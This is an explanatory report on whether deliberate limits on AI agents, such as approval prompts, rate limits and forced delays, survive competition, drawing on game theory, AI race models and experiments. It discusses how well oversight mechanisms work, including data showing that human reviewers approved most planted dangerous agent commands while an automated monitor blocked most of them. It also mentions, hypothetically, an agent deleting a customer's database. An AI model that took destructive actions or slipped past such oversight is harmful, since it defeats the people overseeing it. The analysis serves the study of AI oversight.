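# When limits on the speed, autonomy and action volume of AI agents survive competition

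## What a throttle on an AI agent is, and what it means for one to survive

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. Writing software is the most common use so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, reports that it accounted for nearly half of the agent actions counted among the company's business customers. About 80% of all the actions counted came from agents that appeared to run under some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain steps.

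Many of these safeguards are throttles. A throttle is a deliberate, removable limit that holds a deployed system below what it can do. The company that makes and sells the agent (the vendor), the organisation that puts it to work (the deployer) or somebody else may set the limit. Throttles cause delays and sometimes lost sales, and a rival can usually offer an agent without them. Whether and when throttles survive that pressure is as much a question about competition as about AI. Answering it requires a definition of a throttle that excludes limits that exist for other reasons.

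### Inability, price and ban

A limit on an agent can be separate from its ability, though people tend to assume that a more capable agent will also be more independent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that independence is a design decision. They imagine giving the same research request five times to one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, changing only the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who plans and directs the work. At the higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. A very capable agent ranks low on this scale if it must consult its user before each action.

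They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may often stop for advice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo the action depends on the action itself. For example, requiring confirmation before a deletion does not make the deletion reversible.

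In practice, developers limit agents both out of restraint and because the agents can't do more. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) covers 35 developers of agent products and the ways they reduced risk. Five gave their agents smaller goals to fit what the underlying model could do, which is an adjustment to inability. Eight restricted which tools an agent could reach or how it could use them, which is a throttle to the extent that the agent could have handled more. The test is to lift the limit and see whether the agent then does more and does it competently.

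Something close to this happened in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". A throttle explains only part of such a gap. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and many users may have had only small tasks to delegate.

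A price or a shortage can look like a throttle. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons: the feature needed a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. In December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and credited gains in efficiency. To the extent that the limit rationed scarce computing power, its end is not evidence of whether restraint survives competition. Limiting the release to learn first is closer to a throttle, but outsiders can't tell how much that reason mattered.

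Caps on use raise the same difficulty. OpenAI lists 40 ChatGPT agent messages a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro, and a limit that customers can pay to raise is mostly a form of pricing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems after their release, treats rate limits (caps on how many requests or actions a service accepts in a given time) as the working mechanism for throttling capability. But it also notes that vendors already use them to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out capacity. The number of published rate limits is therefore a poor measure of how many throttles exist.

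A ban removes a task altogether, while a throttle leaves it available in a slower, smaller or more closely supervised form. ChatGPT agent launched with a throttle on some tasks and a ban on others. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News at the launch that the company had trained the agent to ask users' permission for steps with real consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

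### Speed, autonomy and action volume

Throttles on agents hold down speed, autonomy or the volume of action.

A forced delay limits speed. Zac's *Living on the 5-minute clock*, a first-person account written as an AI agent, describes blogging on Dev.to, a site for programmers. The agent needed about 45 seconds to write an 800-word post, but the site accepted only one post every 300 seconds, which cut a potential 80 posts an hour to 12. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the parts of a throttle: an ability, a limit well below it, and a setting that the site could change at any time.

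Delay can also be selective. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, meaning output per unit of time, from pace, meaning how that speed is spread over time. In its example, an agent picks a software component and immediately builds other parts and tests on top of it. A developer who reviews the finished work may find that reversing the choice means redoing most of it. A pause just before the choice would have saved work, but if the pause comes too early, the developer lacks the information to decide. The example shows that two throttles with the same total delay can differ greatly in value. The paper is a proposal and research agenda that draws on 20 earlier sources about slowing down software work, and it measures no effects.

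A fixed delay also takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. An hour's wait makes a ten-hour job take a tenth longer, but it makes a ten-minute job take seven times as long. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found the same pattern in simulations of agents searching for workable hypotheses. Long mandatory waits for authorisation slowed the most intelligent agents disproportionately, because those agents wasted almost no time on failed searches. A delay that customers barely noticed at launch may therefore become their main complaint.

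An approval prompt limits an agent's autonomy by asking a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December 2026, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". It can do the first two steps alone, and could presumably start the request alone too.

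Limits on action volume cap how much an agent does, whether in requests, purchases or money. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa promised spending limits, required approval steps and a list of approved merchants for purchases that agents make on a shopper's behalf. Some developers in *The Perils of Agency* stopped an agent when a task ran past its expected time or budget. These types of limits can overlap. For example, Dev.to's five-minute wait between posts also caps the number of posts at 288 a day.

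### Who imposes a throttle, and who pays for it

Several parties can limit the same agent at once. The vendor chooses the default settings. In Claude Code, the deployer can then fix one approval setting for a whole organisation, and if the deployer doesn't, a user can change it with a keystroke. The website or platform where the agent acts can add limits that neither the vendor nor the user controls, such as Dev.to's waiting time and Visa's spending limits.

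The state could go further. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose legal limits that differ by industry, with hard ceilings above them to guard against society-wide harm. They would measure how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how far it operates without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal, and would adjust all three with "sliders" that act on the model's internal activity. They have not yet tested the method. Their legal ceilings would be a common limit, which binds all competitors at once by agreement or law. A limit is unilateral when a single vendor adopts it and its rivals remain free not to. A platform's rule falls in between. Dev.to, for example, imposes the same wait on every agent that posts there, but the wait doesn't apply on other platforms.

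The burden of a throttle often falls on someone other than the party that benefits. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, considers whether shoppers should have to review and accept the terms before every purchase an agent makes. The firm writes that this would reduce risk more effectively, but "it will also make the product less attractive". The vendor or payment company would then lose customers, while part of the benefit would go to merchants, who otherwise face buyers claiming that the agent exceeded its authority. Large merchants can shift that risk back to the payment platform by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power to do so.

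Throttles reduce deployers' output and take up staff time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that human oversight can undermine the autonomy that agents are sold for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough idea of the lost output. Among business customers that had adopted a mode without step-by-step approval, users of that mode delivered about 25% more finished code changes. Keener users may have been more likely to choose the mode, so the true effect of the approval prompts could well be smaller. Reichel and colleagues add that as agents get faster, the human share of the work grows even if each review takes no longer.

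### Five outcomes

The claim that a throttle "survived" is too vague to check, because the throttle may still exist but do nothing, or may have disappeared because something better replaced it. The cases fall into five outcomes.

| Outcome | What has happened | What an observer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in use | The throttle stands and still changes what the system does | Without it, the agent would act faster, more often or differently |
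| Kept on paper | The rule, setting or part remains but no longer changes what is done | Switching it off would make no difference |
| Replaced | Someone removed it in favour of another safeguard meant to do the same job at lower cost | A named substitute that catches what the throttle was there to catch |
| Repealed | Someone removed it and put nothing in its place | No limit and no substitute |
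| Left behind | It still works, but users have moved to a rival product without it | A falling share of users or work under the limit |

Two of these are easy to get wrong. A vendor has an incentive to describe a repeal as a replacement, so the label should depend on evidence about the substitute. And an observer who studies only the throttled product will miss that users have left it, because the limit still works for those who stay. The Dev.to account is a small example. The same agent also published on its own site, which had no waiting time, and by the end of one Monday it had around 50 posts there and perhaps 40 on Dev.to.

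An approval prompt is a good test of the scheme. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed its user each action that needed permission and waited for a yes or no. According to Anthropic, users said yes 97% of the time. The throttle had not been repealed, since the setting was on, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether it was in use. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. A better measure is how often users refuse the rare command that deserves a no. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, and in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

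On that evidence, the prompt survived largely in name as a limit on autonomy, but it still limited speed because the agent sat idle until somebody clicked. Users put up with most of the delay for a fraction of the protection. The figure deserves some caution because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for a new product. People guarding their own work might do better, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

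On 7 August Anthropic announced that automated review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks an action in place of a person, would become the default on four of its subscription plans. The change took effect for new sessions a week later. In the test, automated review blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Users can still switch back to the old prompt, and Claude Code returns to it after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A full description of the throttle therefore has to name the setting and the date. It was largely nominal before August, and since then it has been optional rather than the default. If Anthropic's figures are right, users were safer after automated review replaced the prompt as the default, so whether a throttle survives and whether it makes users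 safer have to be judged separately.

### Why compare agents with rifles

AI agents have been on sale for only a few years, so they provide only a short record of which limits last. Armies provide a much longer one, but following it requires a few firearms terms. A soldier with a single-shot rifle loads a cartridge by hand for every shot. A repeating rifle holds several cartridges in a magazine, and the soldier loads the next one by working a bolt or lever. A semi-automatic rifle reloads itself and fires once per trigger pull. An automatic weapon keeps firing for as long as the soldier holds the trigger and the ammunition lasts.

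Each of these steps took some work away from the soldier and raised the rate of fire, and at several points commanders decided that the new rate was too high. Some armies bought repeating rifles with a magazine cut-off, a lever that stopped the rifle from feeding from its magazine, so that soldiers had to load one round at a time. The cut-off is comparable to a throttle on an AI agent because it was a deliberate, removable limit set well below what the equipment could do, and superiors imposed it even though an enemy might use the same capability freely. It also lowered the peak rate of fire to control the use of ammunition, much as an approval prompt slows an agent down to control errors. Soldiers could move the lever with a thumb, so the cut-off could remain on the rifle long after they stopped obeying the limit.

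Rifles and AI agents also differ in ways that affect whether a throttle survives, and not all of them make survival less likely. An army's throttle could fall out of use or lose its official backing, but soldiers could not switch to a rival product as customers can, so rifles probably make throttles look sturdier than they would be in a market. A rifle takes years to modify, while a software default can change overnight, which makes an agent's throttle easier to drop and easier to restore after an accident. A soldier under a limit also bore the risk of being outgunned, and so had a strong personal reason to want it gone. An agent's errors, however, often harm outsiders, such as a small merchant left with a disputed sale, who would like the limit to stay but cannot control the setting.

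## Theory: when a competitor can afford to keep a limit

A vendor that keeps a limit its rivals lack usually gives something up, and how long it can afford to do so depends on how those rivals respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work this out. The simplest useful case has two vendors and one limit. The profits below are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

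### Two vendors and one limit

Suppose two vendors sell similar agents that ask for approval before they buy anything. Every month, each vendor decides whether to keep or drop the approval prompt. The table shows one vendor's monthly profit.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the limit | 10 | 4 |
| Vendor drops the limit | 15 | 7 |

If only one vendor drops the prompt, impatient customers switch to it, so it earns 15 and its rival's earnings fall to 4. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other and both pay for more mistaken purchases, so each earns 7.

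In a single month, a vendor earns more by dropping the limit whatever its rival does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if the rival keeps the limit, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops it. Both vendors therefore drop the limit and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Vendors compete month after month, however, so a breach today can cost something later. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next month. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner, and because the market may have changed by next month. Suppose each vendor keeps the limit as long as both have kept it, and drops it for good after any breach. Keeping it forever is worth

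10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

A vendor that breaches earns 15 once and 7 a month from then on, which is worth

15 + 7δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaching when 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, which gives

δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 7) = 0.625.

The threat is credible because once one vendor has dropped the limit, the other earns 7 by following and only 4 by keeping it. At ordinary interest rates, a monthly discount factor is above 0.99, so vendors in a stable market should meet the threshold easily. But a vendor that sees a 40% chance each month of a new product wiping out the present market has a discount factor of at most 0.6, which makes dropping the limit more profitable than keeping it.

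Slow detection raises the threshold. If the breach goes unseen for one extra month, the cheating vendor earns 15 for two months before profits fall to 7. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.625, so δ must be at least about 0.79. The threshold rises to about 0.92 if the vendor earns 15 for six months, and to about 0.96 if it does so for twelve. This assumes that the honest vendor can't detect the breach from its own fall in profit from 10 to 4. It would notice the fall, but it might blame its prices or the quality of its agent.

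Forgiveness also raises the threshold. Because a dropped limit is easy to restore, the two competitors might agree to return to it after a period without it. If that period lasts one month, the threat fails at any discount factor, because a competitor gains 5 from the breach and loses only 3 from the punishment. If it lasts two months, δ must be at least 0.88.

Even patient vendors with perfect information may drop the limit. If each expects the other to drop it, both do, and neither gains by keeping it alone. Whether a limit survives where the threshold allows it therefore depends on what the vendors expect of each other.

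### Changing the payoffs

Now suppose customers value the prompt, so a vendor who drops it alone loses the cautious ones and earns 9 instead of 15. A vendor now earns more by keeping the prompt if its rival keeps it (10 rather than 9), but still earns more by dropping it if its rival has dropped it (7 rather than 4). It is stable for both to keep the prompt or for both to drop it, so the vendors face a coordination problem.

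A vendor's choice now depends more on its confidence that its rival will keep the limit than on its patience. If it puts the probability of that at p, keeping the limit earns 10p + 4(1 − p) on average and dropping it earns 9p + 7(1 − p), so keeping it is better only if p is above 0.75. A shared standard or a believable public promise could give vendors that confidence without any penalty. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two stable outcomes real people would reach, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

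If cautious customers also move to whichever vendor still has the prompt, a vendor that keeps it when its rival doesn't might earn 8 instead of 4. Keeping the prompt is then more profitable whatever the rival does.

When the harm instead falls on outsiders, such as small merchants, the vendors no longer pay for the errors, and each earns 12 when neither has a limit. The earlier threat no longer works, because the punishment is more profitable than cooperation. The vendors would not even want a binding agreement to keep limits.

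Only an outside rule can keep this limit in place. An expected penalty of 5 a month deters a vendor whose rival complies, but it takes 8 to deter one whose rival doesn't. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fines must be twice these amounts. Without the limit, the vendors' joint profit rises from 20 to 24 a month, so the rule does good overall if outsiders would lose more than 4 a month without it.

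In each row of the next table, both vendors earn 10 if both keep the limit.

| Type of limit | Drops it alone | Keeps it alone | Both drop it | What holds the limit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for itself | 9 | 8 | 7 | The vendor's own interest |
| Needs rivals to reciprocate (coordination) | 9 | 4 | 7 | More than 75% confidence in the rival |
| Needs rivals to reciprocate (temptation) | 15 | 4 | 7 | Patience and quick detection |
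| Needs outside enforcement | 15 | 4 | 12 | A penalty from outside the market |

### Leads, prizes and the cost of safety

Most of the published theory is about races to develop AI rather than limits on products already on sale. In nearly all the papers discussed here, firms choose how fast to advance or how much care to take on the way to a more powerful system. A result from these models applies to product limits only if it doesn't depend on the race having a finish line or on a catastrophe that ruins every competitor at once.

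Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If it works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

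When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning is then also s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up, subject to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, this limit is 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

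That result applies fairly well to agent vendors. A vendor can throttle its agents and still make the sale if it is far ahead of its nearest rival, but not if the rival is close. The assumption of a one-off, winner-takes-all contest does not hold, because agent vendors sell to many customers and can respond to each other's moves.

In the model, knowing teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everybody knows them all. The risk is higher with full knowledge because close rivals learn that they are close. This finding doesn't extend to knowledge of conduct in the repeated game, where knowing whether the other vendor has kept its limit is useful because it makes retaliation possible.

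Firms can also keep stricter limits when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by all firms to donate part of the winner's profits to good causes. If the promised share is half, and firms mind the donation half as much as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.67. The firm with a lead of 0.3 can then keep a safety level of 0.45 instead of 0.3. By the same reasoning, throttles should last longer in a market where the second-best vendor still has a good business.

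How tempting it is to breach a limit depends on how much performance the limit takes away. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, express this "safety tax" as a number θ. In their model, the safety a firm gets from a given amount of spending is proportional to its system's performance raised to the power −θ. Doubling performance therefore halves safety if θ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if θ is 0. θ can be negative when only safe systems sell, as in their example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In the two-vendor game, a high safety tax corresponds to the lone breacher's payoff of 15, and a low or negative one to its payoff of 9.

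Jensen and colleagues mainly analyze performance gained through investment, but in a footnote they distinguish this from performance that depends on how a firm sets up its product, such as whether a self-driving mode works only on highways or also on city streets. A highway-only mode is a throttle if the car could also handle city streets, so this is the closest these race papers come to a limit on a sold product. They expect a safety tax in such cases, which is a bad sign for throttles because throttles hold performance back by definition. A throttle can make up for that loss only if customers value something else about it, such as fewer mistakes.

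One of the exceptions deals with products in use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. Each firm bears the cost of its own chatbot's accidents. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit.

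Competition therefore favours safety in this model, but partly because the model assumes that safety investment, unlike a throttle, never makes the product less useful, and because it leaves out catastrophic risks. The importance of who pays for accidents does carry over to limits on agents. A deployer that bears the cost of its agent's errors has a reason to limit the agent, while a vendor that can pass those costs on has less reason to do so.

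Outside rules are harder to design than the penalty calculation suggests. Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels raise investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for two players who invest one after the other. In that model, a weak minimum can leave the product less safe than no minimum. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the other model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. A law that sets a low minimum for approvals could therefore reduce safety, though the two models disagree on this.

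### Shared danger, detection and trust

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the race model closest to the two-vendor game. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at the smaller rate β. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

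The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous a race would be:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), level firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

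With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster (g = 0.9), they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing then reduces growth less.

In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing, just as the threat of dropping the limit for good does in the two-vendor game. Hidden progress weakens the threat. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a lag, it can race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes.

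The tolerable lag rises sharply with the hazard. With the first set of numbers (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety), the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and can't survive at all if it is below the lower one.

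The middle case also applies to throttles, but the high-risk case mostly does not. In the high-risk case, firms hold back because a disaster would destroy them both. If one vendor's agent deletes a customer's database, the rival vendor stays in business and may even gain a customer. Only an accident that turned buyers against agents in general, or led to a ban, would come close to a shared disaster.

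When an agent is on sale, a rival vendor can subscribe to it and see within minutes whether the approval prompt still appears. The rival can't easily see what terms a large customer has been granted in private, or how strict the automated review is, so breaches in those areas are the most likely to go undetected for a long time.

Visibility can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The rival speeds up with some probability whenever the evidence is a strong enough sign that the laboratory has made progress the rival could still match.

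The paper opens with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed the release plans of its competitor OpenAI. Still, when a vendor says it is limiting an agent because the agent is too capable, it is also advertising the agent.

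In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm can't restart development once it stops, and that its rival may be of a type that never stops. The result depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. When trust is medium, stopping together and never stopping are both possible. When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

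The trust required can be small. With the paper's illustrative numbers and an average detection lag of two time units, the boundaries correspond to about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. They are so low because a race in its model ends in certain ruin. In the coordination game above, where vendors without a limit still earned 7, the required confidence was 75%. Vendors deciding about an approval prompt are much closer to the coordination game, so they probably need more trust than firms facing extinction.

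Faster detection can also damage trust-based restraint, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. If both prefer to wait, neither stops. The problem should be milder for throttles, because a vendor that adopts one too early can remove it, while in the model stopping is final.

In the main version of *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when development does. An extension considers danger that persists at whatever level the firms have reached. A firm then stops when the proportional gain in profit from going further is no more than

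λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ is the current rate of disaster, λ′ is how fast that rate is growing and r is the discount rate. Suppose r is 0.1, λ′ is 0.04 and the gain from going further is 0.15. If λ is 0.1, the expression equals 0.20 and the firm stops. If λ is 0.3, it equals 0.10 and the firm carries on. Greater danger has made it less careful, because it has less of a future to protect. A severe danger that isn't growing does not restrain the firm at all.

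The extension fits commercial agents better than the main version does, because their risks come from use and continue for as long as people use them. A vendor deciding whether to remove a throttle would weigh the extra sales against the extra accidents, and the accidents that would happen anyway would barely affect the decision. The idea that a firm in great danger has nothing left to lose applies less well, because it requires a danger large enough to destroy the firm.

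### How much of the hurry comes from competition

A vendor might drop a throttle even without rivals, because the throttle costs money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the haste in AI development is due to competition. Gan models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

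The laboratories move faster in a race than they would under a common rule because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept another month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would do so only for a cut of about 8.3 points, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. As a result, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, while under the common rule development takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

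How much of that difference in risk is due to the contest depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, but removing it second eliminates only 39%, because each factor increases the other's effect. The average is 65%. If the race carries a 25% risk instead, the three figures are 69%, 20% and 44%.

These percentages don't apply to throttles. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, which means the assumptions determine much of the result, and calls the calibration illustrative. The laboratories' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers, the first thing a throttle affects. But the distinction between the two forces still applies. A vendor may drop a limit to beat a rival or because somebody else bears the harm, and ending the rivalry removes only the first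 reason.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little in this model. If one laboratory alone slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A single vendor that throttles its agent might achieve even less, since its customers can switch to an agent without a throttle.

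When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, racing laboratories go faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Automated review could lose part of its safety benefit in the same way if a vendor uses it to replace an approval prompt and users then give the agent longer and riskier tasks.

### Predictions

The models lead to several predictions that history, usage data and market records could contradict.

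- If competition is what removes throttles, vendors should drop them soon after a close rival offers a comparable product without one. A vendor with a long lead should hold out longer. Where a limit disappears with no rival in sight, its own cost is the likelier explanation.
- Limits that customers value should last without any agreement between competitors. A deliberate delay at a stock exchange could be one, if enough investors prefer to trade there.
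- Limits that mainly protect outsiders should last only under a common limit with penalties large enough to matter. Voluntary promises to keep them should fade even when every competitor has signed.
- Where outsiders can check that a rule exists but not whether anyone follows it, the limit should more often be kept on paper than kept in use.
- An accident should bring a throttle back when its cost falls on whoever controls the setting and people can trace it to the missing limit. A steady run of small accidents should change much less, even if the total harm is greater.
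- After a replacement, users should take part of the added safety as extra speed or autonomy, so harm in practice should fall by less than tests of the new safeguard suggest.

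## Experiments: people in simulated races and people approving agent actions

The models assume that a vendor watches its rival and drops its own limit if the rival does. Experiments can test whether people react that way. They can also test the models' assumption that a limit protects somebody while it is in place.

### A race between two invented companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to run a company in a technological race. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Players could see their opponent's last choice, progress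 and accumulated risk.

In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money was in a prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, while losers faced no such risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

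With a maximum risk of 60%, players who never vary their choice can expect to earn these amounts:

| | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Matching the opponent gives the highest payoff in both columns, so the game resembles the coordination problem between two vendors. But a player can easily cheat an opponent who always plays Safe. Playing Unsafe for a single round gives a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of about 7% in a nine-round race.

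Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people facing a 90% risk to play Safe more often than people facing a 60% risk, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

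The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the other two is statistically significant in the raw averages, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the size of the risk mattered.

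The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round on. People chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The coefficient is 0.64 (p = 0.001), or 0.61 (p = 0.002) if the regression also includes the player's first choice. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. A coefficient of this size nearly doubles the odds of choosing Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

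The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, produces a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.28 (p = 0.057). Without these baselines, two players who both happened to be reckless could appear to be reacting to each other. But players can also become reckless by copying each other, and the baselines then hide some of that influence. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates.

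The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficient per step of lead is −0.24 (p = 0.11), or −0.30 (p = 0.048) with the first choice included. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the coefficients sum to a slightly positive effect, so a lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The copying result is fairly solid for an exploratory finding, but fear of falling behind is still a hypothesis.

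### From players to vendors

A simplified game can show whether people react to incentives as a theory assumes, but not how strongly a company would react. This game also made a reaction likely, because players immediately saw the opponent's choice, labelled "Unsafe", and a tiny lead won the entire prize. Agent vendors, by contrast, share a market and can't easily see some of their rivals' choices.

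In the game, players who lost the race could not suffer a setback, whereas a vendor with few customers still has to deal with its agent's mistakes. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or appeal to a regulator. They had about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5, while a company has a reputation and years of future sales to consider. Those differences should make companies more patient than the players, though impatient investors could cancel that out.

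The experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every player had a rival and Unsafe had a higher payoff in every round whatever the opponent did.

The habit of answering in kind probably does carry over. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that strategies that copy the opponent's last move are also common in laboratory versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If vendors are at all like these players, they are more likely to drop a limit because they see a rival break it than to keep it because the risk of accidents is higher.

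### One dangerous command among many

The Safe option in the simulated race was safer, but an approval prompt may not make an agent safer. In Anthropic's study of its own approval prompt, paid testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 (89%).

Automated review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that automated review had allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. Requiring a tester's approval on top of automated review would have raised the share of these obviously dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

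Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Habit is the natural explanation for the fall, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. With one command per tester, we also can't tell whether about a seventh of the testers were vigilant throughout or all of them were vigilant about a seventh of the time. A deployer could select good reviewers only in the first case.

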